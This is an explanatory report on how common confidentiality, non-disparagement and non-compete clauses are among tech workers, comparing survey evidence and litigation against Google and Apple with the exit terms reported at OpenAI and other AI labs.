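# How common restrictive employment contracts are in Silicon Valley, and how AI labs' terms compare

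## The contracts tech workers sign and what "typical" can mean

In a restrictive employment contract, a worker promises not to do certain things, such as share the company's secrets, criticise it, recruit its staff or join a competitor. Many of these promises still apply after the worker leaves. Technology companies in Silicon Valley use these contracts widely, and so do AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that develop the most capable general AI models.

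In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Piper asked four experts in employment law whether these exit terms were normal for Silicon Valley. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to earned equity "egregious and unusual".

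Whether she was right depends on what other tech workers sign, and on what one counts when calling a contract normal.

### Three moments of signing

Tech workers usually encounter these contracts when they are hired, when they receive equity (a stake in the company) and when they leave. The employer offers something different in exchange each time.

New hires receive an offer letter setting out the job and the pay, along with other documents they must sign in exchange for the job. These regularly include a confidentiality agreement (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022, *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*). They often also include an invention-assignment agreement, which gives the company the rights to what the worker creates on the job, and an arbitration agreement, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

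Companies once asked only senior managers for confidentiality agreements. By 2019, Google, Apple and Amazon expected one from every low-level employee and contractor, and even from visitors, according to *Why You Should Be Worried About Tech's Love Affair With NDAs* (Roberts, 2019). ALFA International, a network of law firms, advises that most employers do not need a non-compete from every employee, and that a non-disclosure agreement may be enough for lower-level jobs. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) reports a national survey in which only 10% of employees negotiated over their non-competes. Companies also write confidentiality policies into personnel manuals and codes of conduct, so some rules come without a separate document.

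The equity grant is a separate transaction, though new hires may not notice. An offer letter often mentions future equity, but the company usually means to make the actual grant later, under its equity plan, as the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Equity Comp Awards Traps for the Unwary* (2023). The worker then receives a grant agreement that refers to the much longer plan. Employers frequently offer equity in place of salary, and Business Insider describes tech employees as accepting relatively low starting pay for the chance of a large gain years later. The plan is relevant to restrictive contracts because it determines what workers keep when they leave, so a condition they accepted when they joined may not take effect until then.

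When a worker leaves, the company may offer a separation agreement. Usually the company pays severance, money it would not otherwise owe, and in exchange the worker signs a general release, which waives legal claims against the company. The agreement often includes other promises, such as staying silent about the employer. Courts can enforce the release. Santiago (2026), in *TCS worker signed the severance deal, sued anyway*, reported on an employee of the IT company TCS who signed within a week, initialled every page and then filed a class action, which the court blocked.

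Employers who want workers aged 40 or older to waive age-discrimination claims must already give them 21 days to consider the agreement and seven to revoke it, according to Mondaq's *New York Legislature Advances Proposed No Severance Ultimatums Act*. The proposed act, which both chambers passed on 1 June 2026, would extend these periods to New York employees generally. Littler expected the bill to reach the governor before the end of the year (*New York Legislature Advances New Restrictions on Severance Agreements*, 2026).

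A contract generally requires an exchange, so under ordinary contract principles a party cannot add new terms without giving something new in return. A forum post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, made this argument against OpenAI, but its writer had neither seen the contracts nor researched California law, so the post is weak evidence against the company. Even so, a good question to ask about any exit agreement is whether the company is paying for the worker's silence or offering to hand over what the worker already owns.

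### Vesting, options and tender offers

Whether the worker "already owns" equity depends on vesting. A company grants a block of equity at once, but the worker earns it in instalments by staying. Awards have traditionally vested once a year over three or four years, and some employers have moved to quarterly or monthly instalments, according to Haynes Boone's *Equity Compensation Trends in a Challenging Economic Landscape*. If a grant of 4,800 shares vests monthly over four years, the worker earns 100 shares a month. Someone who leaves after two years has 2,400 vested shares and loses the other 2,400. People don't generally regard that loss as a penalty, since the worker never did the work to earn those shares.

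Startups often grant options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, instead of the shares themselves. If the fixed price is $2 and the share is later worth $10, the holder can pay $2 for a $10 share, a gain of $8. If the share falls to $1, the option is worth nothing unless the price rises above $2 again. The usual alternative is the restricted stock unit (RSU), a promise of the share itself, which keeps some value even when the price drops.

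Options also have to be exercised by a deadline. In a case before the Delaware Courts, an employer interpreted its plan as cancelling all of a leaver's unvested awards, and his vested options too unless he exercised them in time. So even an ordinary plan can leave a departing worker with less than he had vested. The law firm Miller Nash notes in *Tech Layoffs Give Employers and Employees Important Reminder* that some private companies may also buy back a leaver's vested shares under terms in the shareholder agreement. Unlike cancellation, a buy-back pays the worker something.

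People in the industry disagree about how much equity departing employees should keep. Scott Kupor of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has described equity held by former employees as a transfer of wealth from the colleagues who stay and build the company. Ben Kuhn replied that options are pay for work already done, and that letting vested options expire is less like withdrawing a signing bonus than like "clawing back cash you already paid them for their salary". Most tech workers seem to share Kuhn's view of vested equity, which explains the anger in May 2024.

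A Google employee can sell Google shares on the stock market, but someone at a private company has to wait for an occasion to sell, which may take years. One such occasion is a tender offer, an organised sale of equity for cash. CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in an October 2025 tender offer, an average of $11 million each. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million, which the company had raised from $10 million. Employees could not sell during their first two years.

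The company set the date, the ceiling and the waiting period. A private company can therefore put pressure on departing employees without cancelling their equity, since excluding them from the sales would have much of the same effect.

### What each clause forbids

The table defines the promises that recur in these documents. Its examples are about an imaginary engineer, Dana, who has left a company that makes a route-planning app.

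| Clause | The promise | What it would forbid Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement (NDA) | Not to disclose or use information the employer treats as confidential | Describing an unreleased feature to a friend at another firm |
| Non-disparagement clause | Not to say negative things about the employer, whether or not they are true or confidential | Posting that the app crashes often, as every user knows |
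| Secrecy-of-agreement clause | Not to reveal the terms, or even the existence, of the agreement | Telling a reporter that she cannot comment because of what she signed |
| Non-compete clause | Not to work for or start a competitor for a set time after leaving | Joining a rival mapping company three months later |
| Non-solicitation clause | Not to approach the former employer's customers or recruit its staff | Inviting two old teammates to her new startup |
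| General release | Not to pursue legal claims against the employer | Suing over a bonus she believes the company owed her |

A carve-out is an exception written into one of these clauses, such as a line that leaves Dana free to report a safety problem to a regulator whatever else she has promised.

People often call all of these terms "NDAs", and scholarly usage is not settled either. Arnow-Richman and colleagues treat non-disparagement agreements as a particularly broad kind of NDA. But a confidentiality clause restricts information based on where it came from, while a non-disparagement clause restricts remarks based on whether they are harmful. Arnow-Richman and colleagues quote a non-disparagement clause for employees of TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, that covers disparagement "in any manner likely to be harmful to them or their business". Under that wording, a remark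 can breach the clause even if it is true and already widely known.

Piper gave the clearest illustration, in remarks that Whistleblower Network News reprinted. She wrote that confidentiality was normal, but that a former OpenAI employee could breach the non-disparagement term just by telling a friend that the company's latest public research paper was poor. Conversely, a former employee who leaked an impressive result from an unreleased model while praising it would breach confidentiality without disparaging anyone. Leaking a memo that embarrasses the company would breach both terms.

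A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows why the line between criticising a company and disclosing its confidential information matters. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI later dismissed him and two colleagues. The company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three dispute this and believe that their safety advocacy was the real reason. Freedom to criticise OpenAI did not include freedom to share its secrets, and outsiders who cannot see the information will find it hard to judge whether the researchers were fired for criticism or disclosure.

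A confidentiality clause can have the effect of a non-compete if it defines secrets so broadly that a worker can no longer use ordinary skills elsewhere. In *Brown v. TGS Management*, a California appeals court struck down such provisions as de facto non-competes because they kept a former securities trader from working in his field, according to Proskauer's *The Next Wave Of Restrictive Covenants Litigation* (2026).

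### Four meanings of "typical"

A "typical" clause may be one that most firms use, that most workers have signed, that firms ask most departing workers to sign, or whose wording is about as harsh as usual. A clause can be typical in one of these senses and far from typical in another.

The share of firms that use a clause can differ widely from the share of workers who have signed it. If nine startups have ten engineers each, a tenth company has 910, and only the tenth uses the clause, then 10% of firms use it but 91% of engineers have signed it. If a company puts non-disparagement terms only in its separation agreements, a survey of its current staff would find almost nobody bound by them, even though the company asks everyone it lays off to agree to them. Counting only current agreements also gives a different figure from counting past ones. Starr and colleagues found that about 18% of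 American labour-force participants had a non-compete in force, but 38% had agreed to one at some point.

Severity is the hardest of these to measure because clauses with the same name can be mild or drastic. One company's non-disparagement clause may bar public criticism for a year, exempt reports to regulators, and come with three months' salary. Another's may bar criticism for life, with employees losing all their vested equity if they refuse to sign. A survey that recorded only whether workers had signed a non-disparagement clause would count both the same way.

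Much of the argument over OpenAI mixed these questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described non-disclosure agreements as standard practice at many tech companies, and said some employees resented the link between non-disparagement and their shares. Vox's "fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley" and Benton-Hayes's "egregious and unusual" both referred to the threatened loss of vested equity, so pointing out that every tech company uses NDAs doesn't answer them. Their remarks also don't establish how many companies ask departing employees not to criticise them, and that number could be large.

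Her opinion was also a practitioner's judgement, not a count. Counts are scarce partly because US employers do not have to disclose their NDAs to any regulator, as Arnow-Richman and colleagues observe. The agreements also often require signers to keep their existence secret, so a worker who complies cannot truthfully answer a survey about them. The Vox passage that Willison (2024) reproduced describes an OpenAI agreement of this sort, under which even acknowledging the NDA was a violation.

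### Common, enforceable, enforced, feared

How often a clause appears is also poor evidence of whether a court would uphold it. California voids nearly all non-competes, yet Starr and colleagues found them to be common in states that do not enforce them. A company may also never sue over a clause that a court would uphold. A clause may still have an effect even if it is unenforceable or the company never sues over it.

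The best evidence on this point comes from non-competes. A companion study by the same three researchers, *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), used data on about 11,500 people and found that workers with non-competes changed jobs less often, and moved to competitors less often, whether or not their state enforces the clauses. This is an association, and people who sign may differ from those who do not. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) offers an explanation. Employees tend to believe that even plainly unenforceable non-competes, including their own, would hold up, and this mistake likely leads them to pass up better jobs. A research review in Jotwell reports that about 70% of employees in states that do not enforce non-competes wrongly thought they were enforceable.

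Broad confidentiality clauses seem to work in a similar way, though the evidence is testimony rather than measurement. Legal experts told Roberts in 2019 that judges would probably refuse to enforce many of them, but hardly anyone had tested them in court. "Who wants to risk having high-powered lawyers threatening to sue you?" asked Alan Garfield, a law professor at Widener University. Roberts noted that companies faced no punishment for asking people to sign even an outlandish NDA, so they had little reason to narrow one.

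A promise not to enforce a clause does not fully solve this problem. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in October 2026 a Google executive told staff the company would not hold former employees to a lifelong non-disparagement clause in some Google DeepMind contracts in Britain. Employees still wanted the clause removed from existing contracts. One of them, quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, reasoned that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose could only be "to basically intimidate people". It is much harder to measure how many people the clause intimidated than to measure the effect of a non-compete, because researchers can see who changed jobs but have no record of criticism that people decided not to publish.

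## How many tech workers are bound by confidentiality agreements

*Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021) reported that about 57% of American workers definitely or probably had a confidentiality agreement (NDA) in 2017. Among people in computer and mathematical jobs, the share was 72.8%.

Journalists often describe NDAs in Silicon Valley as close to universal. Roberts, in Fortune (2019), wrote that they were as common in the tech world as fleece vests. Michigan Public's *'It Really Is A Gag Order'* (2021), about the former Pinterest employee Ifeoma Ozoma, says that most employees at major tech firms sign one. The survey supports the claim that most tech workers sign NDAs. It doesn't show whether nearly everyone at the big tech companies does, because its computer jobs include people who write software for hospitals and insurers, whose contracts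 may differ from Google's.

### What the Payscale surveys measured

Balasubramanian and colleagues worked with Payscale, a company that sells pay data and software. Between February and August 2017, Payscale surveyed visitors to its website who wanted to know what they could earn. These visitors had a reason to answer accurately, since wrong answers about their jobs would make their pay estimates worse.

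The researchers kept 33,637 of the 66,942 respondents, removing government and education staff, contractors, and anyone who had left out a key answer, among others. Compared with the American workforce, the remaining respondents were younger, better paid and more often women, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the workforce by age, gender, income and whether the employer was a for-profit company. They acknowledge that weighting may not remove differences they did not measure. Because they did not weight by occupation, the 72.8% for computer jobs may be less accurate than the 57% for everyone.

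The 57% combines people who had definitely signed an NDA with those who had probably signed one. Another 8.5% did not know whether they had. If all of them had signed, the share would be about 65%.

The researchers also broke the answers down by occupation and industry. The table shows some of these results, along with separate figures for promises not to solicit the employer's customers and promises not to recruit its staff.

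| Group | NDA | No soliciting customers | No recruiting staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occupations** | | | |
| Computer and mathematical | 72.8% | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| Life, physical and social science | 64.2% | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| Business and financial operations | 64.0% | 30.0% | 24.4% |
| Management | 62.8% | 29.8% | 25.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61.7% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| Sales | 54.0% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
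| Food preparation and serving | 39.5% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 37.8% | 25.0% | 20.2% |
| **Industries** | | | |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 69.2% | 39.7% | 31.3% |
| Finance and insurance | 68.5% | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Information | 65.1% | 33.2% | 25.8% |
| Manufacturing | 60.5% | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| Retail | 49.9% | 22.2% | 20.8% |
| Accommodation and food services | 44.1% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

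Computer workers had the highest rate of confidentiality agreements of any occupation, but the information industry ranked below finance. That industry is a poor proxy for tech because it also includes newspapers, broadcasters and film studios, while an engineer at Amazon might count as a retail worker. The occupation figure is therefore the better guide for engineers, though it leaves out the recruiters, designers and lawyers who work with them and probably sign the same agreements.

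More than a third of workers in kitchens and on building sites had an NDA, so having signed one does not mean that a worker knows anything valuable. Among workers earning below the median, 43.2% had none of the four restrictions in the survey (an NDA, the two promises in the table and a non-compete), compared with 31.4% of those earning above it.

The closest these surveys come to Silicon Valley is a comparison between states. The researchers grouped California with Oklahoma and North Dakota, the three states that did not enforce non-competes in 2017. California has roughly nine in ten of the group's residents, so its workers largely determine the result. In these states 66% of workers had at least one of the four restrictions, compared with 61% elsewhere, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for occupation and industry. Nearly everyone in the survey with any restriction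 had an NDA, so a little under two-thirds of Californian workers probably had one. That figure covers all occupations across the state, not just tech workers in Silicon Valley.

### One clause or all four

The four restrictions could appear in 16 combinations, including none at all. Just three of these combinations covered 82.3% of workers.

| Combination | Workers | Firms, counting clauses they use with all staff | Firms, counting clauses they use with some or all staff |
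|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 38.4% | 22.2% | 5.2% |
| An NDA only | 25.9% | 25.7% | 10.9% |
| All four | 18.0% | 22.7% | 55.2% |
| Any other combination | 17.7% | 29.4% | 28.7% |

These figures exclude people who did not know whether they had signed a given clause. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations to check whether the pattern could have arisen by chance. In the simulations, firms picked clauses at random, with each clause as common as in the data. The real distribution differed clearly from the simulated ones.

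Firms start with the NDA. More than 95% of workers who had any one of the other clauses also had an NDA, but only about half of those with an NDA had promised not to solicit customers. An employer who wants to enforce a non-compete has a particular reason to add an NDA, because a court will ask whether the company also protected its secrets in other ways.

Tech workers' NDAs therefore often come with other restrictions. Computer and mathematical jobs were among those with the highest proportion of workers under all four restrictions. When someone in the industry says "I signed the usual NDA", the document may well also restrict whom they can hire or work for next.

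Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that, within the same firm, workers with all four restrictions earned 5.3% less than workers with only an NDA. The gap came from people outside top management. The estimate is shaky because it rests on about 7,500 people and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Workers with only an NDA earned more than workers with no restrictions, but the NDA probably did not cause this. Firms tend to ask for NDAs from people who know valuable things, and those people earn more anyway. So the survey can't show how an NDA alone affects earnings.

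### What employers reported

A separate Payscale survey asked companies which clauses they use, and the researchers analysed responses from 1,855 American firms. Most respondents were managers or directors, and over half worked in human resources, so they were likely to know. Of these firms, 70.9% reported using NDAs with all employees and another 17.3% with some employees.

The 88% figure for NDA use applies to the firms surveyed, not to American firms in general. The survey was tilted towards larger companies. Only 53% of its firms had fewer than 100 employees, compared with about 98% of American firms. The researchers left the answers unweighted because the two groups were so different.

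"Some employees" can also mean very few. The researchers asked a follow-up question about this only for non-competes. Of the firms that used non-competes with some staff, 62% said they covered at most a fifth of their workforce. Those firms mostly named management, sales and engineering jobs as the ones covered. If NDAs follow the same pattern, an engineer at a firm that uses them selectively is still likely to have one.

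The share of firms that require an NDA from everyone (70.9%) is higher than the share of workers who believe they have one (57%). Some workers may have forgotten what they signed, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies. Payscale did not match workers to their own employers' answers, so these data cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues published a revised version of the study in the *Strategic Management Journal* as *Employment Restrictions on Resource Transferability and Value Appropriation from Employees* (2024). The earnings gap became 5.4%, and firms still tended to use either an NDA alone or all four restrictions. The headline figures also seem unchanged. *Building Human Capital*, a later working paper, attributes the 57% and the 8.5% who did not know to the published version, and deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026)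 cite the 57% and the 88% in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*. People still quote these numbers to describe American work, though they come from answers given nine years ago.

### A lower figure from job seekers

Mark David Gough, a professor of labour relations at Penn State, found a lower rate in his 2024 survey, in which about 45% of workers said they had an NDA, according to HR Dive. In the same survey, 43% had waived the right to join a class action, and 39% had signed an arbitration agreement. Black and Asian workers reported restrictive terms more often than Hispanic and white workers, and women slightly more often than men.

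The workers Gough surveyed were active job seekers. The often-repeated total of "nearly 2,000" also includes the employment lawyers he surveyed for a companion study. Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025) presented the result as the share of "U.S. workers" with an NDA, although job seekers are not a representative sample of people with jobs.

Gough did the research with Lift Our Voices, a group that campaigns against NDAs and forced arbitration and may therefore have an interest in a high number. But the 45% estimate is 12 points below Payscale's, so the sponsor's interest is a better reason for caution about how the group interprets the results than about the estimate itself.

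Several things could explain the gap between 45% and 57%. Someone who is out of work may answer "no" because they have no employer, even if a promise to a former employer still applies. Job seekers may also be more likely to come from jobs where NDAs are rarer. The Payscale researchers, by contrast, included only people employed by for-profit or non-profit organisations, and weighted their answers.

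The wording of the questions may matter as much. Payscale let people say that they had "probably" signed, and the researchers counted those answers as yes. When a survey offers only yes or no, many unsure people will choose no. Both surveys found that about 22% of workers had a non-compete, but they disagreed about NDAs and promises not to solicit. Wording could explain this pattern, because people tend to remember a ban on joining a competitor but may only suspect that their hiring papers included a confidentiality paragraph. If Gough's sample simply came from jobs with fewer contracts, one would expect fewer non-competes as well. This is a guess from a handful of percentages, and the match could be a coincidence.

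People often do not know what they signed, which is a further problem for every survey of this kind. *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters and randomly varied whether the contract contained a non-compete. The researchers knew who had agreed to one, and many of those recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them about it after the job had ended. Short freelance contracts may get less attention than the contract for a permanent job at Google, but a confidentiality term in a long stack of hiring documents is also easy to miss. Surveys that rely on memory therefore probably undercount NDAs.

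### The Blind polls

In a 2018 poll of users of Blind, an anonymous workplace discussion app popular in the tech industry, 15% of tech workers agreed that an NDA had "silenced me or my coworker(s) from speaking up about important issues", HR Dive reported. Tesla had the highest share at 30%, followed by Intel at 20.7% and Amazon at 20.3%.

This is one of the few direct polls of tech workers about being silenced, but it doesn't measure how many of them are, because the question also covers coworkers. If one engineer on a team of ten can't talk about how the company handled a complaint, and the other nine know this, all ten can truthfully answer yes.

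Lift Our Voices cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in which 15.30% of tech employees "felt silenced by their NDA". The number is so close to Blind's that it probably comes from the same poll, but Lift Our Voices omits the mention of coworkers and presents the answers as being about each person's own contract.

Respondents were also self-selected. Another Blind poll, from the same month as many of its 2018 surveys, suggests that few users take part. According to MediaPost's *65% Of Google Employees Surveyed Are In 'Favor' Of Censored China Search* (2018), 7,369 users responded to a yes-or-no question about Google's plans in China. The article lists 42,000 Microsoft employees and 27,000 Amazon employees among the participants, but these must be the app's users at those companies, since they far outnumber the responses. Even if every response had come from Microsoft and Amazon, about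 nine in ten of their users would not have answered.

A low response rate distorts the result when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose NDAs have silenced 50 of a company's 1,000 engineers. Because the subject matters to them, 30 of the 50 answer the poll, but only 170 of the other 950 do. The poll then shows 30 yes answers out of 200, or 15%, although the true share is 5%. The error could also go the other way if silenced people were afraid to answer, even anonymously. A poll ten times larger would still give 15% if each group's response rate stayed the same.

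The company ranking has the same weakness and may also rest on few responses. HR Dive's report does not give the number of respondents at each company, so Tesla's 30% could be 3 people out of 10 or 300 out of 1,000.

State laws restricting NDAs offer better evidence of whether the agreements keep people quiet. Between 2018 and 2020, 13 states limited the use of NDAs to hide workplace problems such as harassment. deHaan and colleagues compared branches of the same company in states with and without such laws. After the laws took effect, branches in the affected states filled vacancies faster and improved on measures such as workplace injuries. The researchers argue that employers had more reason to fix problems once staff could talk about them. They also cite earlier studies that found employees made more negative public comments after such laws took effect. Their paper is an early draft,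 and because the laws dealt mainly with misconduct, it offers little guidance on whether NDAs stop engineers from discussing, say, the safety of an unreleased product.

### What no survey here counts

None of these surveys measures how many people have signed a non-disparagement clause, and Balasubramanian and colleagues name such clauses as a subject for future research. Some of the people who told Payscale they had an NDA may have made this promise too, since Blind observed in 2018 that it was not uncommon for NDAs to include one, but their answers don't show how many. Finding out how often companies ask departing staff not to criticise them requires reading the contracts, such as a set of 36 leaked agreements.

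The surveys also do not give separate figures for Silicon Valley or the AI labs. In the Payscale data, computer work and higher pay both go with a higher chance of having an NDA, and many lab employees do computer work and earn well above the median. The labs also have valuable secrets to protect, so 72.8% is more likely to be too low for them than too high, and it would not be surprising if practically everyone at a lab had signed an NDA. However, this is an extrapolation from a 2017 sample of mostly ordinary employers, taken before most of today's AI labs had become large companies.

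Company-level evidence is starting to appear. WorkLife's *Rise of NDAs has worrisome impact on worker rights and workplace equity* (2025) describes a new index from Lift Our Voices that reports the use of NDAs and forced arbitration at thousands of companies. The index could help someone compare job offers, and it doesn't rely on workers remembering what they signed. A policy paper from the Federation of American Scientists urges government agencies to collect their own data on NDAs.

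## What confidentiality clauses cover and how long they last

Trade-secret law requires workers to keep their employer's trade secrets even if they have never signed an NDA, so a confidentiality clause matters to the extent that it adds to that duty.

### What the law protects without a contract

Under the traditional test, information is a trade secret if it belongs to the business, the business keeps it in confidence, and it is not general knowledge. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a Note in the Washington University Law Review, gives this test and states that protection can last forever if the information stays secret. Most states have adopted versions of the same model statute, which also requires that the information have economic value because it is secret. Since 2016, companies have also been able to sue in federal court.

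If Dana, the engineer who left the route-planning company, gives a rival the code that ranks routes, her old employer can sue her whether or not she signed anything. If she tells friends that the founders quarrel in meetings, it probably can't sue her without a signed agreement, since that fact has no commercial value.

A broad confidentiality clause can make the second disclosure a breach too. It also makes the first case easier to prove, because the company only has to show that the code fell within the definition Dana signed. According to the Note, a firm that can't persuade a court that something was a trade secret may still win for breach of contract. The clause also strengthens the trade-secret claim, since it is evidence that the company kept the information confidential.

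### Three agreements compared

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Adjudication* (2022) quotes the main terms of Google's hiring agreement, an exhibit in a lawsuit brought by employees. Employees promise not to disclose confidential information without written permission and to use it only for Google's benefit. The agreement's examples of such information include research, customer lists, finances, employee evaluations and know-how. Confidential information that employees generate in their work also belongs to Google. When they leave, they sign an "Exit Certificate" agreeing to keep these promises.

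A complaint against Apple by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, quoted the company's definition of confidential information from a frequently asked questions page on its intranet. According to the NLRB, the page's examples included unannounced products, organisational charts, financial forecasts and customer information.

For comparison with a company outside tech, Balasubramanian and colleagues reprinted clauses from a Cabela's agreement that came up in a 2018 court case. Cabela's sells hunting and fishing gear.

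| | Google | Apple | Cabela's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "any information in any form that relates to Google or Google's business", unless generally known | "anything not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple" | A long list, from pricing and source code to "general know-how regarding the business" |
| Must the company mark it? | No such condition in the definition | No such condition in the definition | No, and the agreement rules this out expressly |
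| Carve-outs | Complaints to government agencies and cooperation with them | Wages, hours and working conditions, since a 2025 settlement | None in the reprinted clauses |
| Duration | During and after employment, with no end date | No end date in the definition | During and after employment, with no end date |

The wording used by Cabela's, a retailer, is about as broad as that of the two tech companies. It also explicitly covers other information as well as trade secrets, which is the main thing a confidentiality clause adds to the law.

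At all three companies, the confidentiality promise can cover a document that isn't labeled confidential. Google sorted its information into three classes, and the most restricted, "Need-To-Know", included pay and benefits data. But its hiring agreement covered everything not generally known, whatever its class. Employees therefore have to judge for themselves what is confidential, and a cautious person will treat nearly everything as if it is.

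Google's exception for government agencies allows an employee to report a suspected violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it does not cover sending the same documents to journalists or outside researchers.

### Why the promise has no end date

The Cabela's agreement bars a former employee, for 18 months after she leaves, from recruiting certain colleagues, soliciting customers she dealt with, or doing similar work for a competitor in the United States or Canada. Its confidentiality promise has no such time limit. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern, in which confidentiality agreements may last forever while promises not to solicit customers or staff typically expire.

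One reason is that the interests these clauses protect lose value at different rates. After 18 months, another salesperson has probably taken over a departed colleague's customers, and the colleague has less influence over them. But an unpublished formula can be worth as much to a competitor in its twentieth year as in its first. A fixed end date could also weaken the company's trade-secret claim, because the company would find it harder to argue that it was guarding information its former staff were free to repeat.

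Courts also give companies little reason to put a time limit on confidentiality clauses. In states that allow non-competes, courts generally require them to be limited in time, area and type of work, because a non-compete can deprive someone of a living. A confidentiality clause in theory leaves the worker free to take any job, and courts mostly do not require similar limits.

Even under a perpetual clause, individual pieces of information can stop being confidential, depending on how the clause defines confidential information. Suppose a magazine publishes leaked plans for an unreleased product and the whole industry reads them. Under Google's wording, a former employee may discuss the plans because they are now generally known, but under Apple's intranet definition they remain confidential because Apple did not purposefully disclose them. Information doesn't lose protection under either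 definition just because it is old, so a product plan that the company abandoned ten years ago stays confidential if nobody has published it.

### The lawsuit over Google's rules

In April 2016, Google dismissed a product manager at Nest, its smart-home business. *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism in tech* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that he had posted complaints about Nest's management on Facebook, and that Google said he had broken its data classification guidelines. Google reinstated him in June, but he sued that December as "John Doe". Fortune (2016) reported his claim that Google's agreements essentially barred staff from saying anything about the company, even to each other.

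The employees who joined the suit alleged that they could not write a novel about working in Silicon Valley, or reassure their parents that they earned enough to pay their bills. Google's rules included a statement that they were not meant to limit employees' discussion of pay and conditions with one another, or reports to government agencies. The employees called this statement meaningless, alleging that Google threatened people for disclosing anything at all.

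The trial court threw out the confidentiality claims because it found that federal labour law took precedence over the state laws involved. In *Doe v. Google, Inc.* (2020), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision and let the case continue. During the appeal, Google settled a parallel complaint from the NLRB. It agreed to post a notice for 60 days telling employees that they could discuss wages, hours and working conditions with colleagues, the press and others. The NLRB had declined to pursue Doe's own dismissal because federal labour law does not protect supervisors like him.

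In January 2022 the trial judge ruled on whether the documents were unlawful on their face. Employees won two of their twelve claims, both about their freedom to change jobs. Google's agreement had no non-compete, but the judge held that its confidentiality clause worked as one and so broke California's ban on them. The judge relied on *Brown v. TGS Management*, in which confidentiality terms kept the securities trader out of his field. Google objected that the employees had not shown that the clause prevented anyone from getting a job. The judge rejected this objection because the law does not require a clause to mention new employment explicitly.

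The comparison with *Brown* is open to doubt. The trader's agreement covered information about the whole securities industry, and the judge acknowledged that this was broader than Google's clause, which covered information relating to Google. A trader can't work without using any information about securities, but an engineer can still write software for another company without using Google's unpublished information. Google's clause comes closer to a non-compete if a court reads "know-how" to include skills the engineer learned on the job.

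The ten claims that failed at this stage concerned pay, working conditions, whistleblowing and other speech. The judge thought that the confidentiality section, taken alone, appeared to restrict reports of legal violations, but that the exception for government agencies and the company's instructions for reporting misconduct internally resolved this concern. The employees also objected to a training slide telling staff not to share confidential information with anyone outside Google, spelled out as "A-N-Y-O-N-E". The judge read the slide as being about matters such as products and deals, not whistleblowing. These rulings meant only that the documents alone did not prove Google's practices unlawful.

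The parties settled for $27 million, and the court approved the settlement in December 2023. It covered 96,939 people, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement* (2023) put individual payments at between $20 and $79. The lawyers received $9 million, and three-quarters of the remaining $17.66 million went to the state, which left the employees about $46 each on average. The state's labour agency said the case had led Google to change policies that allegedly stopped staff from discussing pay and conditions. Google admitted no wrongdoing and said that its policies had never unlawfully limited what employees could say. The 2022 ruling on the hiring agreement is still the view of one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

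### Apple and the labour board

Ashley Gjovik, a former Apple employee, filed a charge against the company in October 2021, according to the NLRB's *Apple Inc* docket. The agency's prosecutors followed with a complaint in September 2024, alleging that several of Apple's policies unlawfully restricted workers' right to organise.

In an April 2025 settlement, Apple agreed not to enforce the existing definition of "proprietary information" in its confidentiality agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025). The change applied to employees nationwide. In the accompanying notice to employees, published by the NLRB, Apple renamed the category "Apple Confidential Information" and clarified that it does not include wages, hours and working conditions.

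The settlement made it safer for Apple's employees to compare salaries, but it didn't free them to discuss unreleased products. Federal labour law gives the NLRB little power to go further. The California Court of Appeal explained in the Google case that the NLRB does not protect whistleblowing unrelated to working conditions. The NLRB had earlier refused to protect a nursing-home employee who reported concerns about patient care. By the same logic, an engineer who reported concerns about a product's safety could not expect much help from the agency.

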